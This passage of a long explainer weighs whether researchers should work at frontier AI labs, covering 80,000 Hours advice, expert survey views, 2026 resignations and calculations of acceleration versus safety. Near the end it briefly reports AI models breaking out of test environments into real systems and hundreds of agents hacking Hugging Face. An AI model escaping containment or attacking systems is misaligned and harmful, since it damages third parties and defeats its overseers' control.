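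The calculation leaves out how publication helps the leading lab's competitors, which could make the race closer. It also assumes that the group can predict what the lab will discover. An outside group rarely can, but it can often tell whether a lab would have any reason to look for a given result. A lab would look for a method that makes its products more reliable, but is much less likely to look for a test that exposes their faults. Such a test also does little to speed up AI, so researchers can usually publish it without waiting.

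## How much does it matter who employs the researcher?

Even when a researcher can choose what to study, the employer usually decides how the result is used. Suppose the honesty method comes with a test that measures how often a model lies. One company might refuse to release any model that fails the test. Another might build the method into its next product, advertise the better score and spend the extra income on a larger training run. The research could delay a dangerous release at the first company, but it would mostly bring transformative AI closer at the second.

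The employer also decides whether findings stay private and whether work stops when a system looks unsafe. A university group that finds its model deceiving people can stop without losing much. A frontier lab that stops may lose customers and staff to a competitor, so anyone thinking of working there has to ask whether it would stop.

### What a responsible employer would need

In the 80,000 Hours survey, the respondent listed as Expert 3 opposed capabilities work in general but allowed it only if the team works entirely in private, understands how dangerous its research is, and is able to hold back an unsafe system. The last condition is hard to meet because a team that sincerely wants to hold back may still fail to notice that its system is unsafe. Expert 3 thought noticing this was much harder than trying to align the system.

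Every team that reaches this point has to judge correctly whether its system is safe. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking an unsafe system for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them does so is 41%. A careful team can therefore do harm if its discoveries help the others reach this point sooner.

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 and published in 2022, gives a longer list of conditions. The last column of the table suggests what an outsider could look at for each.

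| Dimension | What the project needs | What an outsider can look at |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Leaders who deserve trust and really control the AGI | Who can overrule the chief executive |
| Research closure | The ability to keep results inside the project | Whether it publishes ways to build stronger models |
| Strong operational security | Protection against spies and thieves | Known leaks and thefts |
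| Common good commitment | A firm commitment to use AGI for everyone's benefit | What the owners and investors can demand |
| Alignment mindset | People who expect alignment to be hard and look for ways it could fail | Whether warnings have ever delayed a launch |
| Requisite resources | Enough money, computing power and talent to compete | How its models compare with the best |

The need for resources conflicts with several of the other conditions. A company gets the money to stay at the frontier by selling products and promising investors growth, and both make it harder to stop. The frontier labs have the resources, so the dispute is about the other five conditions.

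Expert 11 proposed a very different test, based on the view that the risk depends mostly on whether the first two to five companies to develop transformative AI can deal with each other and the public in good faith. If they can, they may be able to agree on rules that prevent many smaller labs from doing something rash. On this view, a capabilities job at a large lab is worth taking if the employee improves those relations enough without deceiving anyone. Expert 11's example of a big enough improvement was getting one lab to lower by 1% its estimate of the chance that another lab would betray it after building transformative AI first. An improvement of 0.1% might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough.

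There were two exceptions. Someone who thinks of a way to bring AGI six months closer should probably not tell their employer. People who can't judge whether they are improving relations between labs should probably stay out of capabilities research. The second would exclude most junior engineers, who have little say in how their company treats its rivals.

Expert 3's condition of privacy need not conflict with Expert 11's condition of good faith. Rivals tend to distrust a lab that works in secret, but a company can keep its training methods private while telling others how capable its models are and what has gone wrong with them.

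### The case for joining a careful lab

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists ways a responsible frontier lab could help prevent a catastrophe, including setting standards that other companies copy, warning the world when its own tests reveal a danger, and lobbying for useful laws. The first may already have happened. Anthropic introduced a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies within about a year. Safety researchers at such a lab also get stronger models and more computing power than they would elsewhere, although much of their work doesn't require either.

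Employees can also influence the company. Expert 10 called them part of an organisation's "conscience", but recommended that they spend at least 95% of their working time doing their job well, because managers listen more to criticism from people who perform well.

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints a post in which Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, describes another motive. He says people at Anthropic believe they have to get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. If they are right, even capabilities work at Anthropic could reduce risk by making it more likely that the most careful company is in the lead.

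Critics reply that safety work at a lab helps the lab keep scaling up its models. Even Expert 8, who favoured such jobs, conceded that a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides evidence of later problems or encourages a company to deploy a model it would otherwise have considered too risky.

A defender can answer that, without the safety work, only a cautious lab would have slowed down. Suppose a new system has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, and other research halves that risk for each year a lab waits. A safety team then finds a method that halves the risk immediately.

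| Type of lab | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless: launches now, whatever the risk | Launches now at 20% risk | Launches now at 10% risk |
| Careful: waits until the risk is 5% | Launches in two years at 5% risk | Launches in one year at 5% risk |

Safety research therefore accelerates only the labs that were willing to wait for it, and does the most direct good at labs that would have gone ahead without it. But a reckless lab may not use the method unless it is cheap or improves the product.

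Launching earlier can also make the world safer. Suppose the reckless lab is 18 months from launching, and the first system launched determines the outcome. If the careful lab doesn't have the method, the reckless lab launches first at 20% risk, or 10% if it would use the method itself. If the careful lab has the method, it launches first at 5% risk. But launching earlier reduces risk only if the careful lab keeps to its risk limit while a rival is catching up, when it will be most tempted to abandon that limit.

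Outsiders find it hard to tell which labs are careful, since every lab can call itself responsible. Expert 9 recommended looking at the team as well as the company. Some companies that safety advocates often criticise have teams that care about alignment, while others that talk a lot about safety have large teams working to accelerate capabilities. The job matters too. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful systems from theft is useful however responsible the company is, but that working in its communications department is not.

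### Does one employee make a difference?

If one more researcher adds only a six-thousandth to the field, as Expert 8 estimated, a year of that person's work brings transformative AI 88 minutes closer.

Eighty-eight minutes is a small acceleration, but one person's contribution to safety is small too, so the size alone doesn't show that the harm is unimportant. On the earlier assumptions, a safety researcher moves the safety field forward by almost nine hours a year, and each minute of acceleration cancels ten minutes of that field's progress. The 88 minutes therefore cancel about 20 months of one person's safety work. If there are 100,000 capabilities researchers instead of 6,000, a year of capabilities work cancels only about five weeks of safety work.

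Expert 8 wasn't very worried about it either, but for other reasons. They thought faster progress at the time reduced safety only slightly, and that the skills and influence a researcher gained would matter much more. They also said the argument did not apply to major labs or funders, whose decisions affect many researchers at once.

The harm is less evenly spread if, as Expert 9 believed, a few top people do much of the work. Suppose 100 of the 6,000 do half of it. In a year, each of them brings transformative AI nearly two days closer, which cancels a year's work by about 50 safety researchers. Each of the other 5,900 brings it about 45 minutes closer, which cancels ten months of one person's safety work. Frontier labs try hard to recruit the top 100, so people with an offer from one of these labs may not be average.

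Now that AI systems do much of the research, most employees probably have less effect than these head counts suggest, but the few people who decide what those systems work on may matter more than before.

80,000 Hours isn't convinced by the argument that refusing a job changes nothing because the company will hire the next applicant. The company probably chose the best applicant it could get, so the next one would do the work less well. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talented people. If the next applicant leaves another AI company to take the job, that company has to replace them, and so on until somebody joins from outside the field or a job stays empty. One person's refusal can therefore reduce total capabilities work by more than the difference between the two applicants' output.

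Someone who joins a lab's safety team shouldn't claim credit for everything they do there, since the lab might have hired another good researcher instead. They make more difference if few people have their skills, or if the next applicant would be less willing to object to an unsafe launch.

### Coming to share the employer's views

People who join a lab planning to stay critical may not manage it. Expert 1 found that employees of capabilities labs tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and a wish to fit in were significant causes. Expert 4 described how this might happen. Someone joins a lab to learn skills, makes friends there, comes to admire the systems, and ends up thinking that people exaggerate the danger, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

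Experts 1 and 4 both still thought some of these jobs were worth taking. Expert 1 was most enthusiastic about alignment researchers who spend part of their career inside the labs and part outside. Expert 4 recommended taking a capabilities job to learn skills only to people who keep friends who worry about AI and continue to read about the risks. For someone who wanted to influence the company, Expert 4 recommended very senior jobs but not junior ones.

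Money can have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", meaning high pay, often with rewards for staying, that keeps people in jobs they think they should leave. An earlier version of its advice recommended saving enough to live on for 6 to 12 months. Anthropic became a public company in November 2026, so employees who own its shares can see every day how a slowdown might affect their savings. People who give away everything above what a nonprofit would pay them can be more confident that they aren't staying for the money, although prestige and friendships can still influence them.

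But recent statements from Anthropic suggest that its employees have not stopped worrying. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If they are adopting a company view, it may be the belief that Anthropic has to win the race, which would be as convenient for the company as thinking AI is safe. We can't tell from these statements how much working there changed anyone, because Anthropic attracts people who were already worried.

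Researchers outside companies can also engage in motivated reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who spent most of his career at a university, admits in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

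80,000 Hours has advised people on this choice since June 2023, when it described working at a leading lab as an important option that was complicated to assess. It thought that advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and might be beneficial. It said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and declined to recommend one over the others. A reader replied that the choice of lab was important and asked for a firmer opinion.

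The organisation became more cautious in August 2024, mainly because of events at OpenAI. The board had dismissed Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, but he regained control after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety staff had resigned, citing a lack of support. OpenAI had also financially pressured departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and stopped only after a public outcry.

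The revised advice says that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies probably accelerate progress towards dangerous systems, including those in sales, design and fundraising as well as research. It recommends avoiding these jobs unless one trusts the company enough to "feel awesome" about its being a force for good. It still describes some jobs in safety, security and governance as among the best ways to reduce the risk. It calls the rule of thumb "pretty reasonable" in many cases, but not always decisive.

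In early September 2026, the page was still mostly the 2024 text, with small additions such as a mention of OpenAI's legal struggle to end its nonprofit's direct control of the business. It still named Yann LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, although he had left the company. Its judgements of particular companies are therefore best treated as out of date, but its advice on different kinds of jobs is less dated.

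80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* is more urgent, telling frontier lab employees that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". Its examples include current OpenAI employees, whose concerns about the company's political activities led it to make new commitments. It also praises Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo for work they did after leaving OpenAI. Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*.

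80,000 Hours discloses ties to the AI industry in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the wider movement 80,000 Hours belongs to has grown too close to AI companies. These ties are a good reason to compare 80,000 Hours' advice with advice from people who have no such connections. They don't make the advice wrong, though, and it has been more critical of AI companies since 2024.

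### Resignations and calls to slow down in 2026

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter on pacing automated AI development, and by September Nolan put the number at more than 1,300. Most of the signatories could keep their jobs while asking for rules that would bind every company, so they gave up much less than they would have by resigning. But the letter shows that many more people share these worries than the few who quit.

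Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The rule of thumb is most clearly meant to prevent this kind of work. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt locked in a race. He thought agreements between American labs had become more achievable, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

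Two people still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Marks said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

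MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that neither company immediately answered requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". According to Nolan, executives at both companies have denied that safety and capability inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Even if that is true, Coxon's worry remains, because a more powerful model's rare failures can do more damage.

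David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in early October and told Simon that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years and thought frontier labs needed the rigour of a nuclear plant (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He argued that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures grow as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

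Robinson's argument is a serious problem for the idea that a company can learn to make models safe by releasing them gradually. Trial and error works as long as people can recover from each mistake, but once a single failure could be catastrophic, the company has to prevent it the first time.

A few days later, Bengio published his letter urging frontier lab employees who care about safety to leave. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes their dilemma. If they stop, less conscientious people may replace them, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton had already left to join METR, the independent evaluator, where he hopes to show that outsiders can check what AI companies do.

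The effect of leaving depends on a person's job and on the company. If capabilities researchers left in large numbers, both careful and reckless labs would slow down. If safety researchers left, a careful lab would have to wait longer before launching, but a reckless lab would launch just as soon, with a less safe system. Bengio's advice is therefore easiest to defend for people who do the work Coxon did. For safety researchers, the case for it depends on whether their employer uses their findings to decide when to stop and whether they could do useful work elsewhere.

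Leaving can also give people influence. MPR News says that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, far more than an ordinary researcher could reach from inside a lab. Later resignations will probably attract less attention.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and made detailed proposals in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and to let the government block risky training. He also suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his September call, but that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory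 capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

A binding rule could do much more than one person's choice of job. If each 60-day wait delayed transformative AI by only six days, it would have the same effect as about 100 of Expert 8's average researchers giving up capabilities work for a year. Companies can't easily arrange such waits themselves because, as Benton points out, they could face antitrust lawsuits if they agreed to hold back together. Until a law changes this, a lab can keep racing without contradicting its leaders' calls for a slowdown.

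### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can learn more from what a company has done than from what it says it values, especially if keeping its word was expensive. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team in 2023, but the team reportedly didn't get it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and disbanded its successor in February 2026, after 16 months. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes an outside report that collects other complaints about OpenAI's leadership and safety culture.

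The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) says that Anthropic has also removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. This is directly relevant to Expert 3's condition that a team must be able to hold back. Anthropic might still stop, but employees and outsiders can no longer point to a promise if it doesn't.

Both companies did pause some work in the summer of 2026, after their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. So an incident can interrupt them, at least briefly. But OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, within weeks of the announcements.

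Incident reports are useful too, but the number of incidents is a poor measure of a company's safety. A company that looks carefully and reports honestly may seem worse than one that does neither, and luck also affects the count. Benton thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as the attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. We can learn more from how quickly a company reported an incident, whether outsiders investigated it, and what the company changed afterwards. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic allowed METR's October assessment, though with heavy redactions.

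Employees' statements have their own biases. People who resign are more likely than most to be unhappy, while those who stay have shares and friendships to protect. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, says that he is speaking only for himself, but that he showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. Statements are most convincing when they go against the speaker's interests, as when Hubinger admitted that his own company has no plan for superintelligence. He was able to say so and keep his job, which also counts in Anthropic's favour.

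Some of a lab's conduct is hard to interpret from outside. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A lab that keeps dangerous research private has to punish leaks, but a lab that wants to silence critics might dismiss them and give the same reason.

Independent ratings make companies easier to compare. AI Lab Watch scored them on criteria including governance and how well they seemed able to assess their models' risks. When 80,000 Hours checked in 2024, Anthropic had the highest score, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. That ranking is now old, and even the top-ranked company may not be safe enough.

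Laws can require companies to disclose evidence they might otherwise withhold. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require these reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone won't deter a frontier lab, though bad publicity might. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

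Benton wants companies to disclose more than this, including near misses, how fast their models are improving, and how close they are to building AI that can improve itself. Job applicants can ask about these before they accept an offer. They can also ask who has the power to stop a launch, when that person last used it, and whether a safety researcher who disagrees may say so in public.

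## When should a researcher depart from the rule of thumb?

A researcher with a promising project, a careful employer and full control over publication still has to decide whether to go ahead. Calculations like the earlier ones can help, but most of their numbers are guesses, and the person guessing usually wants to do the project. So researchers need to know how much to trust their own estimates when they conflict with the rule of thumb.

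### The aim and the policy

Philosophers distinguish what makes an act right from the procedure people should use to choose their acts. Suppose drunk driving is wrong only because it endangers people. Some drivers could get home safely after three drinks, but people who have had three drinks are bad at judging whether they can. They will do better if they never drive after drinking than if they decide each night, even though they will sometimes pay for a taxi they didn't need.

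Dan Hendrycks made a similar argument for the more cautious policy he and Mazeika had suggested, which was to avoid capability side effects altogether. In a later online debate, he accepted that the underlying aim is a better ratio of safety to capabilities. But he thought this ratio was a poor guide to everyday decisions, because researchers are unsure what their work will lead to, companies have strong incentives to make models more capable, and competition and motivated reasoning distort people's judgement. He also wanted a measurable standard, especially if the number of safety researchers was to grow large.

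A critic who had done early work on training from human feedback rejected both the aim and the policy. The critic preferred a project that yields ten units of safety and one of capabilities to a project that yields one unit of safety and no capabilities, although the second has an infinite ratio. The critic would instead measure a project by its safety progress minus its acceleration times some exchange rate, as the earlier calculations did. This is a good objection to ranking projects by their own ratios, but it doesn't apply to raising the world's ratio, because the larger project usually raises that more too.

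The disagreement about policy is more serious. The critic thought that avoiding all safety work with capability side effects would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. Hendrycks replied that many topics, including honesty, have no such side effects. The critic disagreed, especially about honesty, because of its commercial value.

They were partly talking about different things. Hendrycks counted only gains in general abilities as side effects, not everything that makes a product more valuable. He agreed that companies are more likely to deploy a system that people consider safe, but thought this sped up AI very little compared with direct work on capabilities. He added that someone who worried about every such effect would have to stop discussing AI risk in public, since those discussions also draw attention and investment to AI.

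His policy is therefore less strict than it sounds. It would allow the honesty method as long as the method left models' general abilities unchanged. But it ignores money, which was probably one of the main ways RLHF sped up AI.

The critic had more sympathy for a narrower rule against building larger models just to study their dangers sooner. Such work improves capabilities deliberately, so it probably accelerates AI more than research that improves them by accident. It can also wait, because other people will eventually build the larger models and safety researchers can study them then. A strict rule does little harm if it only delays research, but much more if it prevents the research altogether.

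### Reasons to distrust one's own exception

Researchers have a personal interest in finding exceptions, since nobody gets credit for a project they dropped. The critic noted that even in safety research, people tend to overvalue being first to do something others could do just as well later. Expert 5 in the 80,000 Hours survey warned readers not to fall for "paper-thin excuses about far-flung dreams of alignment relevance".

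Hendrycks and Mazeika considered one common excuse, that a team has the purest motives and so must build powerful AI before anyone else. They doubted that any team could reliably keep a large lead. Even if one could, they thought putting the same resources into safety might reduce the risk more.

A researcher can allow for these biases by treating the rule of thumb as evidence. Suppose that proposed exceptions have an average value of −1, with a standard deviation of 1, where positive values are good for the world. Suppose too that the researcher's estimates have a typical error of 1, in either direction. The best guess about a project is then halfway between −1 and the researcher's estimate, so the researcher should go ahead only if that estimate is above +1. If the typical error were half as large, the estimate would deserve four times as much weight as the average, and an estimate above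 +0.25 would be enough.

A newcomer therefore has more reason to follow the rule than someone with a good record of predicting what research leads to. If the researcher also tends to overrate their own projects by 0.5, both thresholds rise by 0.5. The average is hard to estimate because nobody has a list of past exceptions and their effects.

### The unilateralist's curse

People who can each act alone will do too many harmful things, even if none of them is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this to an auction in which the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the prize. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, released a few there, thinking they would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

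Suppose ten people independently judge an act whose true value is −1, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16% chance of making an error above +1 and therefore approving of the act. The probability that all ten refrain is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, so there is an 82% chance that at least one person goes ahead, even though most of them judged correctly.

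The table shows how this changes if the act needs more than one person's approval. The last column is for a useful act with a true value of +1.

| Approvals needed out of ten | Chance that the harmful act goes ahead | Chance that the useful act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 82% | Nearly 100% |
| Two | 49% | Nearly 100% |
| Three | 20% | Nearly 100% |
| Six, a majority | 0.2% | 99% |
| All ten | Nearly 0% | 18% |

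Asking for a few more approvals prevents most of the harm and almost never blocks the useful act. But requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the unilateralist's curse, and cite United Nations Security Council vetoes as an example.

One of the three kinds of remedy that Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for people to share their evidence and reasons before they decide. This may settle the disagreement, but it is risky when the evidence is itself the dangerous information, and people may still disagree afterwards.

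People who can't talk to each other can require a higher estimate of an act's value before they go ahead. Each person assumes they are the most optimistic and asks what the act would be worth in that case. If the true values of acts average 0 and vary as much as people's errors in estimating them, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With four people, this threshold lowers the chance that someone carries out an act with a true value of −1 from about 50% to 9%. An act with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

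People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote. Someone who can't arrange a vote can imagine one, and act only if they think most of the others would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action, though that person may have poor judgment.

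Researchers can pause their work collectively. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for continuing.

A vote on capabilities research would need carefully chosen voters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among the people able to do something leaves out anyone who decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never learned how. Many followers of the rule of thumb are in that position, so a vote limited to people who can train frontier models would favour training them.

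### When does the curse apply?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people often use the argument to stop someone else from doing something. Bostrom and colleagues take a similar objection seriously. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to leak them, so Daniel Ellsberg would have kept them secret if he had followed an imagined vote. But people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. And in the past, deference to authority may have discouraged independent action so much that the curse partly corrected for it. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so they need that correction less.

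*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect everyone who can act alone. People who know that they might be the most optimistic can allow for it by setting a higher threshold for acting. Researchers who have already done this shouldn't raise their threshold again just because someone mentions the curse.

The curse matters more for publishing a discovery than for doing ordinary capabilities work. One person who publishes a secret method makes it public, however many others would have kept it secret. But if only one of ten people takes a capabilities job, the field gains only one worker, so the most optimistic person has not decided for the rest.

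A researcher may also act on a belief that hardly anyone else shares. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that improving language models is rational for anyone who believes they are the safer kind of AI. The people who believe this most strongly are the most likely both to act on it and to have overestimated how safe language models are. The argument may be correct, but anyone relying on it should check whether well-informed people who don't work on language models agree that these models are safer.

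### What a strict rule would lose

The curse justifies caution but not a complete ban. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano worries about a safety community that avoids any problem whose solution would make AI more useful. Such a community would lose practical skill as well as specific research results. People who have made complicated training methods work can better judge which alignment proposals are feasible, and they will need that experience even if the eventual solution is nothing like RLHF.

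One alignment researcher who decides case by case what to publish finds it stressful and never knows whether the decisions are right, but still thinks it far better than a blanket policy. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey offers a way to make such decisions. These are the questions that Expert 6 would ask about a project:

- Does it remove a bottleneck on the way to AGI? It matters less if other people are doing similar work, or if the result depends on the details of today's hardware or models.
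- Will it encourage others to work on such bottlenecks or to spend more on large models? It might also encourage people to work on alignment.
- Will it make progress faster or slower around the time of AGI?
- Does it make misaligned AI more likely? Alignment training can make a model more useful without giving it a much better understanding of the world, which many people see as a main source of the danger.
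- Does it make new alignment research possible, or help AI do that research?
- How will people use the results, and who will learn about them?

Expert 6 thinks that publicly removing a bottleneck is probably harmful overall, though not obviously so, and advises researchers to avoid such work, even if it would be good for their careers, unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or the team can limit the harm. Most academic work on machine learning doesn't fall into this category. Expert 6 tells students not to worry, because most student projects affect little besides what the student learns.

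If a project aims at alignment but also affects a bottleneck, Expert 6 recommends discussing it with other people first. Most of these discussions should end with a decision to go ahead, because one project that isn't trying to speed up AI probably accelerates it much less than the many projects that are. That is a sensible expectation for an average project, but researchers working on the few harmful ones may not recognise the harm without the discussion.

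### The test for dangerous virus research

Reviews of dangerous virus research use a stricter test than weighing benefits against risks. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund experiments that might make a virus more able to cause a pandemic. It required, among other things, that there be no feasible, equally effective way to answer the same question with less risk. An experiment could therefore fail the test even if its expected benefits were larger than its risks.

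A team that wants to build a stronger model to study deception should first check what it could learn from existing models. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar point to people who say they must advance capabilities to study long-term dangers. They argue that there are already many important and neglected safety problems to work on, and that safety researchers can leave general progress to the rest of the field and use the results later.

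The comparison with virus research has limits. A secure laboratory can study a dangerous virus without hurting anyone, as long as the virus doesn't escape and nobody misuses the results, but a new training method speeds up AI when a company uses it as intended. Keeping the method secret helps only if the people who know it don't use it to speed up their own AI development.

The virus test is also too strict when the harm is very small. Insisting on the safer experiment makes sense when an escaped virus could kill millions of people. But if one version of an AI project would bring transformative AI two minutes closer than another and save a safety team a month of work, the team should choose that version. A funding agency can also enforce its conditions by refusing to pay, but it has no such power over an AI company that uses its own money.

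### A method that makes models honest and cheap

Suppose a safety team develops a version of the honesty method that makes models report when they are uncertain. A developer can also use that uncertainty to identify which training examples a model still needs, and halve the cost of training by skipping the rest. The safety benefit is hard to separate from the saving, because anyone who understands how the method works could guess how to use it to cut training costs.

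Judged by its topic, this is safety research. By Expert 6's first question it removes a bottleneck, because it makes large models cheaper to train. Whether the team should go ahead depends on what happens to the method, so it makes some rough assumptions:

- Cheaper training makes capabilities research 10% faster.
- Companies would find the saving a year later without the team's help, but wouldn't notice that it could make models more honest.
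- The gain in honesty is worth 120 days of safety research if every developer uses the method, and 60 days if only the leading lab does.
- Each day of acceleration does as much harm as losing ten days of safety research.

If the team publishes, capabilities research goes 10% faster for a year, which brings transformative AI 36.5 days closer. The harm equals losing 365 days of safety research, which is three times the benefit.

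The team could instead give the method only to the leading lab. Suppose binding conditions stop this lab from building a more dangerous system until its safety work meets a standard that outsiders can check. Cheaper training then gets the lab to that limit sooner but doesn't let it go further. The main remaining danger is a leak. If there is a 10% chance that somebody leaks the method immediately, the expected harm is a tenth of 365 days, or about 37 days.

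Without binding conditions, the lab uses the savings to build its next model sooner. Because the lab is in the lead, this brings transformative AI forward by about as much as publication would.

| What happens to the method | Safety gain in days | Harm in days | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team publishes it | 120 | 365 | −245 |
| A lab with binding conditions keeps it | 60 | 37 | +23 |
| A lab without binding conditions keeps it | 60 | 365 | −305 |

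Keeping the research secret at a lab without conditions is the worst choice here, because the acceleration is the same and no other developer gets the safety gain. But several facts could change these conclusions.

The balance is positive only if the chance that the lab abandons its conditions is no more than about 7%. Few researchers could be that confident about a company, especially since Anthropic has already removed a pledge to stop.

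Publishing looks better if others are close to finding the saving. On these assumptions, each day of the team's lead over them cancels one day of safety research, so publishing does as much good as harm if companies would otherwise find the saving in 120 days. Publishing would also do slightly more good than harm if a day of acceleration cancelled only three days of safety research instead of ten. If a day of acceleration cancelled 100 days, the work would be justified even at the careful lab only if the chance of a leak were no more than 1.6%.

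The timing of transformative AI could matter even more. The computing power used for frontier training runs normally doubles about every five months, and halving the cost of training has a similar effect to one doubling. If transformative AI might arrive before companies would have found the saving themselves, the method could bring it forward by as much as five months. That would do as much harm as losing about four years of safety research.

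A lab far behind the leader would do less harm with the method, as long as the saving didn't help it catch up. The safety gain would also be smaller, because the lab's models would be less likely to become the first transformative AI.

Ideally, the team would find another way to make models admit uncertainty, one that doesn't reveal how to train them more cheaply. It could then publish that method and get most of the 120 days with little acceleration. Following the virus test, the team should look for such a method before developing the dangerous one further.

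### Review before the work starts

A balance of +23 days is too small to act on when each number could easily be wrong by half. The team has a personal interest in a positive answer, and other teams with similar ideas may be making the same calculation. The team should ask for outside opinions before continuing, including from people who are likely to object.

The reviewers should be unlikely to share the team's mistakes. Five colleagues from the same lab may all overestimate its willingness to stop, so their approval adds little. A better group might include someone who opposes most capabilities work, someone who knows what companies are already developing, and someone with no stake in the lab. The reviewers should not each have a veto, because even a good project would then often be blocked.

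Telling reviewers about the method also risks a leak. If five people are each 99% likely to keep it secret, there is about a 5% chance that at least one won't. On the assumptions above, that risk is equivalent to losing 18 days of safety research, which is most of the project's expected benefit. The team could reduce the risk by telling reviewers how large the saving is and whom it would help, but not how the method works. Reviewers could then check most of the calculation, but not whether other people are about to find the same method.

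Public review can work for other kinds of evidence. One commenter on *Principles for the AGI race* would be happy for a US government project to continue advancing capabilities despite some remaining danger, but only after it published its safety case (its argument and evidence that the system is safe). Researchers around the world would also have to examine the safety case and mostly conclude that, with certain precautions, deception probably wouldn't be a problem. A company can publish much of that evidence without explaining how it trained the model.

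The team also needs written rules for sharing what it finds along the way. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* recommends that researchers publish low-risk work widely but, if work could greatly advance capabilities, share it first with only a few trusted people and organisations. One long-time supporter of interpretability research has proposed a cross-organisation network whose members would share results freely but promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

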